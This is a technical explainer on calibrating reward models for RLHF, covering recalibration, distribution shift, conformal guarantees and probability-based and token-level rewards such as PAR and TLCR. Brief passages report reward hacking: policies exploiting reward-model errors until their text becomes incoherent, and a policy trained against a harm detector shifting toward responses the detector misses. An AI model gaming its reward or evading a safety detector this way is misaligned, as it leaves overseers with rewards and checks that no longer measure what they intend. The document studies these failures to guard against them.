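### Why recalibrated gaps may not add up

A reward model gives each output one score, so the score gap between outputs A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Temperature scaling preserves this property because it divides all three gaps by the same number, but isotonic regression applied to the gaps generally doesn't.

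Suppose a classifier gives A a 0.82 chance of beating B and B the same chance of beating C. The two logits, each about 1.52, add up to 3.03, so A has a 0.95 chance of beating C. Now suppose isotonic regression replaces each confidence with the share of correct predictions in its bin of the earlier table.

| Comparison | Original probability | Isotonic probability | Isotonic logit |
|---|---|---|---|
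| A over B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| B over C | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| A over C | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.73 |

The first two logits now add up to 2.31, so A would have to beat C with probability 0.91 instead of 0.85. No set of scores, one per output, can reproduce all three probabilities.

Training a policy requires a reward for each output, and a developer might use the recalibrated logit of beating a fixed reference response. The choice of reference is arbitrary, but it changes how strongly the policy favors one output over another. With C as the reference, A gets 1.73 and B gets 1.15, a gap of 0.58. With B as the reference, A gets 1.15 and B gets 0, a gap of 1.15. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.8 with C as the reference and by 3.2 with B.

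Any other curved function of the gap has the same problem. If a non-decreasing function f satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all gaps, it must multiply every gap by a constant. Temperature scaling is therefore the only recalibration that always preserves the order and additivity of gaps.

A developer could instead apply isotonic regression to each output's score. The differences between the new scores would then be additive, but each prompt's arbitrary zero point would affect which steps of the fitted function its outputs fall on. This makes more sense for classifiers trained on single outputs, whose scores have a natural zero.

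Additivity can also conflict with calibration before any correction. Thies and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each pair of items on two real-world ranking datasets, and the resulting probabilities were well calibrated. Converting them into one score per item made the calibration poor. Such conversions don't always harm calibration this much. Zadrozny (2001), in *Reducing multiclass to binary by coupling probability estimates*, combined the outputs of several two-class classifiers into one set of class probabilities that were calibrated in experiments. A developer who needs one reward per output can look for a similar compromise, but should test its calibration again.

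### Why recalibration doesn't reveal intensity

Suppose a classifier gives the spelling pair and the medical pair the same gap of 4.6. Any function of the gap alone will give both pairs the same new value, however many held-out labels the developer uses to fit it. Berta and colleagues explain that recalibration can't improve a classifier's ability to tell cases apart and may make it worse.

Separate temperatures for different kinds of prompt can at least change the ratio between the reward gaps on one kind and those on another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the same reward score may correspond to different levels of quality in coding and creative writing, which a single correction for all prompts can't capture. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses a different scaling factor for each training pair.

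Calibrating a reward model doesn't necessarily bring its reward gaps closer to the strength of the preferences. Suppose the model is overconfident about medical answers and needs a temperature of 2 there, but is already calibrated on spelling. The correction halves the reward gaps for medical answers and leaves those for spelling unchanged. The probabilities are now accurate for both, but training puts less weight on avoiding dangerous advice, relative to spelling, than it did before.

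### Combining reward models, setting thresholds and requesting labels

Recalibration is still useful when a developer combines reward models, because it gives their scores a common unit. Suppose a helpfulness model scores A above B by 4 and a safety model scores B above A by 3. Adding the raw gaps puts A ahead by 1. If the fitted temperatures are 2 for the helpfulness model and 1 for the safety model, the rescaled gaps are 2 and 3, which puts B ahead by 1. Both gaps are now the log-odds of a judge's pick, so a model no longer gets more weight just because its raw scores are larger. The developer still has to decide how much safety matters relative to helpfulness.

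Separate temperatures also don't correct for mistakes that the models share. Adding the scores from two copies of the same calibrated model doubles every gap without adding evidence. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino avoid this by fitting the weights on all the models' scores together. They used four small language models to score answers to grade-school math problems, and fitted the weights on 200 solved problems. When Gemma 3 1B generated the candidate answers, choosing the one with the highest weighted score raised accuracy from 43.7% to 62.8%. The best selection rule without fitted weights reached 59.4%. Their method can also give a model a negative weight if its scores tend to be higher for wrong answers, whereas a temperature is always positive.

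Thresholds benefit from calibration too. A rule that blocks any response with more than a 5% chance of being harmful works as intended only if the estimated chance is accurate. Calibrated reward scores can also help a developer decide when to stop training, because further training has diminishing returns at high scores, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) points out. A policy that already wins 95% of comparisons can gain at most five percentage points, however much its logit rises.

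Calibration can also indicate when to ask people for more labels. Temperature scaling matters when the rule uses a fixed risk, such as asking for a label whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. The Llama model's temperature of 9 raises a stated 1% chance of error to 38%, so a person should check that prediction. This estimate holds only for outputs similar to those in the held-out set, and reinforcement learning keeps changing the outputs that the reward model scores. If a developer instead always sends the least confident 10% of cases to a reviewer, temperature scaling changes nothing because, as *Safety-Flag* emphasizes, it preserves the order of the cases.

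## Confidence on outputs unlike the training data

Developers measure a classifier's calibration on labelled cases from a particular distribution, so a classifier that is calibrated on those cases can still be badly overconfident on others. This matters when the classifier supplies a reward, because training changes the policy's outputs, and users later send prompts unlike the labelled ones.

### The same classifier on a different mix of cases

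The earlier classifier gives the longer of two answers a 0.70 chance of winning on every prompt. The longer answer actually wins 95% of the time on explanations and 45% on quick commands, so the classifier is calibrated when the two kinds of prompt are equally common. The table shows what happens when the proportions change.

| Prompts that ask for explanations | Confidence in the longer answer | Comparisons the longer answer wins |
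|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.70 | 85% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 70% |
| 20% | 0.70 | 55% |

In the last row, the classifier is overconfident by 15 percentage points, even though its weights and the judges' preferences have not changed. With logits as the reward and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 2.3, but a 55% win rate justifies a factor of only 1.2.

A classifier that gives the longer answer 0.95 on explanations and 0.45 on commands would stay calibrated at any mix of the two. Separating more kinds of cases therefore protects calibration when the mix changes, but no classifier separates every kind. Among commands, for instance, beginners might prefer the longer answer more often, and the share of beginners could change too.

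### New prompts, new responses and new judges

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) call a change in the prompts *prompt shift* and a change in the source of the responses *response shift*. The judges, or the standard they apply, can also change.

Responses shift during RLHF even when the prompts stay the same, because training is meant to change the responses. Suppose readers prefer longer summaries up to 60 words and shorter ones beyond that, and a simple reward model can only add a fixed reward per word. The starting policy writes summaries of 20 to 50 words, so the best-fitting reward per word is positive. Once the policy writes 80-word summaries, that reward has the wrong sign, and more labels on the short summaries wouldn't correct it.

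Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that this problem is general. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the starting policy's responses usually isn't the one that best fits a later policy's, even with unlimited labels. Their remedy reuses the old labels but gives each pair a weight

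$$w=\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{chosen})}\cdot\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{rejected})}$$

where π is the current policy and π_start is the one that wrote the responses. If both responses have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. Retraining the reward model with these weights at intervals gave better policies than standard RLHF and DPO on a summarization task and a chat task. But Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the method becomes less reliable as the policy moves further away. It also can't supply information about 80-word summaries if the labelled data contain none.

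The weights leave out the judges' preference for one response over the other because the method assumes this preference hasn't changed. New judges break this assumption. In the database example, 55% of judges were newcomers who wanted the long answer. If 80% of a product's users are experienced instead, the long answer wins only 20% of votes, but the classifier still gives it 0.55. The text is identical in both cases, so no test for unusual text could detect the change, and the developer needs labels from the new judges.

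Public datasets often differ in all three respects at once. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others. Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF contain human choices, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. The table shows the accuracy of models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

| Trained on | Tested on Chatbot Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
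| Chatbot Arena | 74.1% | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4% | 70.4% | 63.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4% | 58.0% | 77.7% |

Some datasets are harder to predict than others, so the fairest comparison is within a column. On HH-RLHF, the models trained on other datasets were 12 to 16 points less accurate than the one trained on it. On Chatbot Arena, the model trained on GPT-4's labels did as well as the one trained on Arena's own human votes, but it had about 15 times as much training data, so this doesn't show that changing judges is harmless.

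The implicit rewards that DPO learns were about as accurate as ordinary reward models on data similar to the training data, but their accuracy averaged 3 points lower on data unlike it.

### Does confidence fall along with accuracy?

A reward model with 54% accuracy does limited damage if its confidence also falls to about 0.54, because the reward gaps then shrink. Early research on neural networks gave reasons to doubt that its confidence would fall this way.

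Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out the consequence. Start with an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Beyond some point, αx stays in a single region forever, and the gap between the logits of two classes is

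$$\alpha\,(v_1-v_2)\cdot x+(a_1-a_2)$$

where the v's and a's are that region's weights and offsets. Unless the two classes have identical weights there, the gap grows in proportion to α for almost every x, and confidence approaches 1. If the gap is 0.3α − 1, for example, confidence is 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.993 at α = 20. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, but confidence still approaches 1 as α grows.

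The theorem requires inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't apply directly to image classifiers, whose pixel values have a fixed range, or to reward models, whose text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It does show that a network's confidence needn't fall merely because an input is unlike its training data. Hein and colleagues lowered image classifiers' confidence on noise and unrelated images by also training them to give all classes equal probability on noise. Accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

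In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether a temperature fitted on ordinary data still works on altered data. They applied 16 types of distortion, such as blurring, to images at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept calibration error low on clean and slightly distorted images, but the error rose sharply with stronger distortion. Scaling still did better than no correction on these images, though averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better. On advertising data in which the researchers had randomly replaced some of the categories describing each case, the fitted temperature gave a worse Brier score than leaving the probabilities unchanged.

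Similar failures appear in recent language models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested several confidence corrections on new languages and subjects. It reports that one correction based on token probabilities worked well on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when fitted on one set of math problems and applied to another. A correction that learned from other features held up better.

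LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured prompt shift and response shift separately for reward models in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a reward model trained on English, including a dataset of summaries, and translated the prompts (the texts to be summarized), the responses (the summaries), or both into French, Spanish and German. The last column of the table was calculated for this report by adding the calibration error to the accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the model was overconfident throughout.

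| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 87% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 86% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by almost 7 points but confidence by only about 1, so the model became more overconfident. Translating only the prompts lowered confidence more than accuracy, which improved calibration even though the model made more mistakes.

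LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they changed a modest share of the words in the responses, accuracy again fell faster than confidence. When they changed many more, confidence dropped too, and calibration became better than on the original text. The results for heavily scrambled text are hard to interpret, because a label for two readable summaries may not apply to two meaningless ones. A policy in training usually writes fluent text that differs somewhat from the labelled responses, so the results for modest changes are probably the better guide to calibration during training.

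These results come from one fairly small reward model. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found related errors in process reward models, which consistently overestimated the chance that a partial solution would end in the right answer, especially on harder problems and when weaker language models wrote the solutions. Their scores don't depend on which solver will finish the solution, although a strong solver is more likely than a weak one to complete the same partial solution correctly. Recalibration removed most of this bias.

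### A judge that stayed calibrated during training

The strongest evidence that calibration can survive a changing policy comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their judge is a language model of about 27 billion parameters with an added output layer trained for multiple-choice decisions. It produces a reward in three steps:

1. Ask whether the final answer to a math problem is correct, and read off the probability of "correct".
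2. Ask again with the two options in reverse order, and average the probabilities.
3. Apply Platt scaling to the result.

They fitted the two Platt parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and froze both parameters. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps, with 256 answers per step. They used an answer key to record which of these 25,600 answers were correct, but not to compute the reward.

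For comparison, they ran the same training with a judge built on the same language model, using the same prompt, averaging and calibration labels. This judge had no special output layer, so its reward came from its next-token probabilities.

| Measure | Decision judge | Next-token judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error on the policy's answers | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score on the policy's answers | 0.077 | 0.106 |
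| Average reward minus true accuracy, during training | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Only correct answer out of eight ranked first | 59.3% | 52.3% |
| Policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test after training | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The decision judge's average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout, and there was no sign that the policy was finding wrong answers that the judge overrated. The judge's calibration on other models' answers carried over to the policy's answers, even as those kept changing.

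The policy scored 72.2% on MATH500 before training. Training on the decision judge raised this to 76.8%, almost the same as training on the answer key (76.9%), while random rewards raised it only to 72.8%. But the decision judge's advantage over the next-token judge was 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so the better-calibrated reward may not have produced a better policy.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to their use of Dr. GRPO, which learns only from differences among the eight answers to each problem. In 57% of these groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so even a perfect judge would have found no difference in correctness. Better ranking could help only in the other groups.

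The calibrated predictions were too high for a policy trained only on problems it usually failed. The average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The mix of cases had changed, since 36% of answers in the calibration data were correct. If only the proportions of right and wrong answers had changed, and not their features, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 0.36. A predicted probability of 0.50 should then have become 0.27, but Platt scaling with frozen parameters doesn't make this adjustment.

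On fixed sets of answers in four other subjects, the parameters fitted on math lowered the decision judge's calibration error but raised the next-token judge's. Calibration remained difficult in programming, where code that the decision judge rated above 0.9 before Platt scaling was correct only 74% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model reading code without running it can miss errors that a hidden test would expose. Recalibrating on 100 labelled programming answers reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

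The training experiments covered only math problems, with one run per reward and a policy much smaller than the judge. The researchers also work for FuturixAI, which built the judge. Still, recording the ground truth for every answer during training is a much stronger test than checking calibration once on a fixed benchmark.

The judge assessed correctness, which is easier to check than preference strength. A final answer in math is right or wrong no matter who judges it, and an answer key could test whether rewards of 0.80 were accurate. There is no answer key for how much more a user values safe medical advice than correct spelling.

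### Why conformal guarantees lapse

A developer who wants a guarantee rather than a good track record can use conformal prediction, which doesn't assume that the classifier is accurate. Suppose the developer knows the size of the classifier's errors on 99 held-out cases. If those cases and a new one all come from the same source, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of being one of the five largest. A margin equal to the 95th-smallest held-out error will therefore cover the new error 95% of the time.

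This argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about their errors. Prompt shift alone can break this condition. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) used a conformal method to decide when language models should answer a question and when they should abstain. After calibration on an easier dataset, two of the three models had error rates several times the target on a harder one. Recalibrating on 25 labelled prompts from the harder dataset restored control of the error rate, but the models then answered fewer questions.

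Training a policy against a detector creates a more persistent problem. Suppose a developer sets a detector's threshold so that it misses 5% of a frozen policy's harmful responses, then trains the policy with a penalty for every response the detector catches. If caught responses become a tenth as likely relative to missed ones, the ratio of caught to missed responses falls from 95:5 to 9.5:5. The policy produces fewer harmful responses, but the detector now misses 34% of them. The miss rate measured on the frozen policy no longer applies, because training favored responses that the detector misses.

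In *No Free Checker*, a survey of methods for checking robot behavior, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction. The guarantee from conformal failure detection holds for a frozen policy but weakens for a policy trained against the detector. New labels can restore the guarantee for the current policy, but the next round of training changes the responses again. Wan and colleagues note that methods that recalibrate continuously guarantee results only in the long run, not after any fixed number of cases.

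Statisticians have extended the theory to some of these situations. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) covers cases where a model's training data influence which inputs it later receives, while the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) that conformal prediction can in theory handle any distribution, but the most general version takes too much computation to use.

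These extensions give valid intervals for a policy chosen in advance. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues point out in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) that using the intervals to choose the policy makes the choice depend on the calibration data, which voids the guarantee again. They start from a policy known to be safe and cap how much more likely the new policy can make any response. If no response can become more than three times as likely, and 2% of the safe policy's responses contain false claims, at most 6% of the new policy's responses can. The method uses labelled responses from the safe policy to find a looser cap that still keeps the expected error rate within the developer's limit. This guarantee covers new responses from the policy, but it assumes that the same response to the same prompt would still get the same label. If the judges or their standards change, the developer has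 to calibrate again.

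## Rewards made from probabilities, for whole responses and for single tokens

A developer who trusts a classifier's probabilities still has to choose whether to use the logit, the probability or the log-probability of beating a reference response as the reward. The table shows how much each reward increases when the output's score rises by one unit.

| Gap to the reference | Probability of winning | Next unit on the logit scale | Next unit on the probability scale | Next unit on the log-probability scale |
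|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.380 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.186 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.072 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

On the logit scale, raising the chance of winning from 0.993 to 0.998 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.500 to 0.731. Azar and colleagues consider this potentially undesirable. On the probability scale, the second increase adds about 55 times as much reward as the first.

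When an output improves, its probability and log-probability rise by almost the same amount if it was already good, but by very different amounts if it was bad. Raising the gap from −5 to −4 adds 0.99 to the log-probability and only 0.01 to the probability. Training on log-probabilities therefore puts the most weight on improving outputs that nearly always lose, while training on probabilities puts the most weight on outputs that win about half the time.

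### A log-probability reward for whole responses

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* derives the log-probability reward from a goal. Call a response good if a judge would prefer it to the reference response. The policy should then produce what the starting model would produce, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this target is

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,P(\text{good}\,|\,x,y)$$

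Training on a reward u with a KL penalty leads to a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(u/β). At β = 1, the two expressions match if u is the logarithm of P(good | x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gives

$$u(x,y)=\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{reference}})\big)$$

At β = 1, a developer could get the same policy by sampling from the starting model, having a judge compare each sample with the reference response, and keeping only the samples that win. A smaller β raises P(good | x, y) to the power 1/β, so β = 0.1 is equivalent to keeping only samples that win ten independent comparisons. If two responses have a 0.95 and a 0.70 chance of winning, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 1.36 at β = 1 and by 21 at β = 0.1. Using logits as the reward would multiply those odds by 8.1 at β = 1.

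The reference response determines where the reward starts to flatten. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. Using one fixed reference score for every prompt gave worse results than training on raw scores, because pairwise scores have no common zero across prompts. Subtracting a reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, because a constant added to all scores for a prompt cancels out.

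The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, using several KL weights. At every distance from the starting model, the log-probability reward led to higher win rates than the raw score, measured with both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. Policies trained with the log-probability reward also relied less on patterns that the reward model overrated, such as lists or advice to consult a professional.

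Log-probabilities also give sums of rewards a clear meaning. If judgments of a response's helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, adding the two log-probabilities gives the logarithm of the chance that the response is good in both respects. Suppose one response has a 0.9 chance of beating each reference, and another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Both pairs of logits sum to 4.39, so a reward made from raw scores rates the responses equally. Their chances of being good in both respects are 0.81 and 0.45, a ratio of 1.8 in favor of the first.

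The paper presents the flattening curve as reflecting diminishing returns, and warns that Bradley–Terry rewards "don't automatically correspond to utilities". Log-probabilities don't either, because "good" is defined only by whether a response wins. A response that adds a missing comma and one that adds a life-saving warning get the same reward if each beats the reference 99% of the time.

### Preference As Reward

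The probability itself is the reward in Preference As Reward (PAR), a method from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. It samples M responses from the starting model for each prompt and averages the policy's chance of beating each one:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_m)\big)$$

Averaging the probabilities gives a different result from averaging the gaps. If an output scores 5 more than one reference output and 1 less than another, the average gap is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but its average probability of winning is 0.63. In tests, one reference output worked about as well as ten.

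Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should rise quickly at first, then flatten toward an upper limit. The policy starts as a copy of the model that supplies the references, so its gaps begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. They expect the limit to help most in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training algorithm in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict future reward. Very large rewards make this harder to learn.

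They prove that the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor applied at each step. They used γ = 0.999, which makes this limit one million, so the theorem explains little about the stability of their runs. Leaving aside the KL penalty, a single reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, and this simpler fact supports the idea better.

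The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, and the table gives results after one pass through the data. MT-Bench uses a language model to give answers in two-turn conversations a score out of 10.

| Reward | Length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-probability | 47.6% | 4.82 |
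| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score led the policy to exploit the reward model's errors until its text became incoherent. But the KL weight β was only 0.005, which restrains a policy much less when rewards are large. In a separate test, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate of a policy trained on raw scores. The rescaled score in the table also prevented the collapse, even though it doesn't flatten. Dividing a reward by a constant is equivalent to raising β, so most of PAR's advantage over the raw score may come from smaller rewards rather than from the sigmoid's shape. The shape seems to matter more in long runs, because PAR's win rate held up during a second pass while the rescaled score's fell.

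The log-probability reward did much worse here than in the PaLM 2 experiments, which compared policies at equal distances from the starting model. The reward has no lower limit, which may have hurt its performance at such a small KL weight.

PAR made less difference with GRPO, which already puts rewards on a common scale. On Qwen3-4B-Base, a GRPO policy trained on raw scores finished with a win rate of about 84%, compared with 81% for PAR. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint in a run. Its main benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer, which gave the developer more time to stop training. They found that PAR's probabilities matched judged win rates only up to about 0.8, so a reward of 0.95 wasn't a reliable estimate even of the chance of winning.

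### Winning as the goal

A developer who simply wants the policy to win comparisons can use a win probability as the reward without any theory of preference strength. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, go further and argue that preference data alone can't support any other kind of evaluation. They impose two conditions:

1. For a single prompt, output and rival, the evaluation must rise with the probability that a judge prefers the output.
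2. For a mixture of prompts, outputs or rivals, the evaluation must be the average over the mixture, weighted by how common each one is.

Any mixture breaks down into single cases, so every evaluation that meets both conditions has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h\big(P(y\text{ preferred to }y')\big)\big]$$

where y is the policy's output, y′ is the rival's, and h is an increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. If h is the logit, it is the average Bradley–Terry reward plus a constant, and if h is the logarithm, it is the average log-probability. The theorem therefore allows all three scales and doesn't choose between them. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, and training has no KL penalty and optimizes perfectly, the choice makes no difference, because the best policy always gives the highest-scoring output. With a penalty, the function h determines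 which improvements come first.

The ordinary win rate is easy to interpret. If users choose between two chatbots, raising one chatbot's chance of being chosen from 0.70 to 0.95 gains it 25 more wins per 100 comparisons, however strong or weak the users' preferences are.

But a policy can raise its win rate while neglecting what matters most. Suppose the rival always answers safely and spells correctly, and a tie counts as half a win. The policy loses on 5% of prompts because it gives dangerous medical advice, loses on another 10% because it misspells a word, and ties on the rest. Correcting the advice would raise its win rate by 2.5 percentage points, while correcting the spelling would raise it by 5. A policy can also raise its win rate while ignoring minorities, such as the 45% of judges who want the short database answer.

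### How TLCR scores single tokens

*TLCR*, short for token-level continuous reward, gives every token its own reward and presents the classifier's confidence as a measure of how strongly people prefer that token. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses, and revises the rejected response to make it more preferable with as few changes as possible.
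2. A program finds the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns the rejected response into the revised one. Tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced get a negative label, and tokens that it added or used as replacements get a positive one. All other tokens are neutral.
3. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to predict these labels from the prompt and the text up to and including the token. The loss is cross-entropy, with a target of 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative ones and 0.5 for neutral ones.
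4. During PPO, each token gets the reward 2D − 1, where D is the discriminator's output.

For example, if GPT-4 changes "Jacob Zuma" to "Cyril Ramaphosa", the tokens in the first name get negative labels and the tokens in the second get positive ones.

The researchers used Llama-2-7B for both the policy and the discriminator, and averaged the results over three runs. They also tested fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, where a token got 0 if the larger of D and 1 − D was below 0.6.

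| Method | MT-Bench score | TLCR's win rate against it on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 3.90 | 84.9% |
| PPO with one reward per response | 4.68 | 77.2% |
| PPO with one reward per response, trained on GPT-4's revisions | 4.21 | – |
| Fixed token rewards | 4.89 | 60.8% |
| TLCR | 5.04 | – |

GPT-4 wrote the revisions and also judged both benchmarks, so it might favor policies trained on its edits. But a conventional reward trained on the same edits did poorly, so access to GPT-4's revisions can't explain the whole gain. Five people also each chose the best of four methods' responses to 100 prompts, and they picked TLCR's 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

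### Does the discriminator measure degrees?

TLCR did better than fixed rewards, which its developers take as support for their claim about degrees of preference. But none of the labels records a degree. A corrected spelling and a corrected dose both produce positive tokens with a target of 1. The discriminator reportedly predicted 81.4% of held-out labels correctly, but those labels also came from GPT-4's edits, and accuracy doesn't measure how strong a preference is. The developers didn't measure calibration.

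The loss suggests a different reading of D. Among tokens that look alike to the discriminator, let q₊, q₋ and q₀ be the shares with positive, negative and neutral labels. Cross-entropy is lowest when D equals the average target, so

$$D=q_++\tfrac12 q_0,\qquad 2D-1=q_+-q_-$$

If the discriminator has learned these averages accurately, the reward is the expected value of a label worth +1, 0 or −1. Very different probabilities for the three labels can give the same expected value.

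| Labels among tokens that look alike | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All neutral | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half positive, half negative | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half positive, half neutral | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Three-quarters positive, one-quarter negative | 0.75 | 0.5 |

An output of 0.5 can therefore mean either that a token doesn't matter or that it matters but the discriminator can't classify it as good or bad.

This reading explains why continuous rewards might beat fixed ones even if every good token were equally good. Suppose D is 0.61 for a group of tokens whose labels are all either 1 or −1, never neutral. The fixed version gives each token a reward of 1, although 39% have negative labels. TLCR gives each 0.22, the average label. If D were 0.59, the fixed reward would drop to 0, but TLCR's would fall only to 0.18. TLCR's rewards therefore contain less error from uncertain classifications, and this alone could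 improve the policy.

The rewards may still reflect how serious a flaw is. Because GPT-4 has to make as few changes as possible, it may leave small flaws alone more often than serious ones. Serious flaws would then have a larger share of negative labels, and lower rewards. This is the argument from choice frequency, applied to one model's editing habits instead of human judgments. But some edits have nothing to do with preference. If GPT-4 changes "the dose is" to "the doses are", the harmless word "is" gets a negative label.

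### A test that separates confidence from severity

Some labels in machine translation do record how severe an error is. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used a model called xCOMET to mark translation errors as minor, major or critical. They then trained the same English-to-French system with different rewards for each grade. Before reinforcement learning, the system scored 86.01 on COMET-22, an automatic measure of translation quality.

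| Reward for tokens that are correct, or in a minor, major or critical error | COMET-22 score |
|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | 85.87 |
| 0, −1, −5, −25 | 85.97 |
| −1, −2, −4, −8 | 85.90 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 87.17 |
| 25, 5, 1, 0 | 82.20 |

Treating all errors alike did about as well as two of the graded scales. Only one scale improved on the starting system. Its largest step is between correct tokens and minor errors, and its smallest is between major and critical errors, the reverse of standard severity weights. Ramos and colleagues attribute its success to gradual changes in reward. The scales also differ in size and in where they place zero, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing an error's severity.

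A cleaner experiment would vary how serious an error is separately from how easy it is to detect. Researchers could insert four kinds of error into good answers:

| | Easy to detect | Hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | A misspelled common word | A slightly wrong publication date |
| Serious | Advice to drink bleach | A dose ten times too high |

People would first confirm the difference in severity by choosing which error they would rather have corrected. Researchers would then train a discriminator on positive, negative and neutral labels, as in TLCR, with no information about severity. If its confidence reflects degrees of preference, both serious errors should get lower rewards than both trivial ones. If it reflects expected labels, the easily detected errors should get the lowest rewards, regardless of severity.

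The researchers could also reverse a random 20% of the labels for one kind of error and train again. For errors that were always labeled −1, the expected label would rise to −0.6. If the reward also rose, that would show that confidence can change while people's preferences stay the same.

The last step would be to train one policy on 2D − 1 and another on the probability of an error multiplied by its severity. The second reward uses confidence as a measure of how reliable a classification is, and takes the size of the harm from a separate measurement. If the severity grades add useful information, the second policy should make fewer serious errors than the first at an equal distance from the starting model.

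### Why the zero point affects length

PPO adds up the token rewards across a response. Removing all negative rewards from *TLCR* made the policy's responses longer, and removing all positive ones made them shorter. In both cases, the policy also moved much further from the starting model.

Suppose a policy adds 100 tokens of padding, half with a reward of 0.2 and half with −0.2. The padding leaves the total reward unchanged. If the developer replaces negative rewards with zero, the same padding raises the total by 10. When all the rewards are zero or negative, extra tokens can never raise the total, so the policy does best by stopping early.

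When each token gets its own reward, the choice of scale can also favor longer or shorter responses. Probabilities are always positive, so using them directly rewards length, while log-probabilities are always negative and penalize it. Logits and 2D − 1 are both zero for a neutral token, which avoids either effect if the discriminator is accurate. But even a small bias adds up over a long response. If D averages 0.51 on neutral tokens, using 2D − 1 adds 8 to the total reward over 400 of them, as much as eight tokens that are certain to be positive. The TLCR paper lists discriminator bias among the method's limitations.

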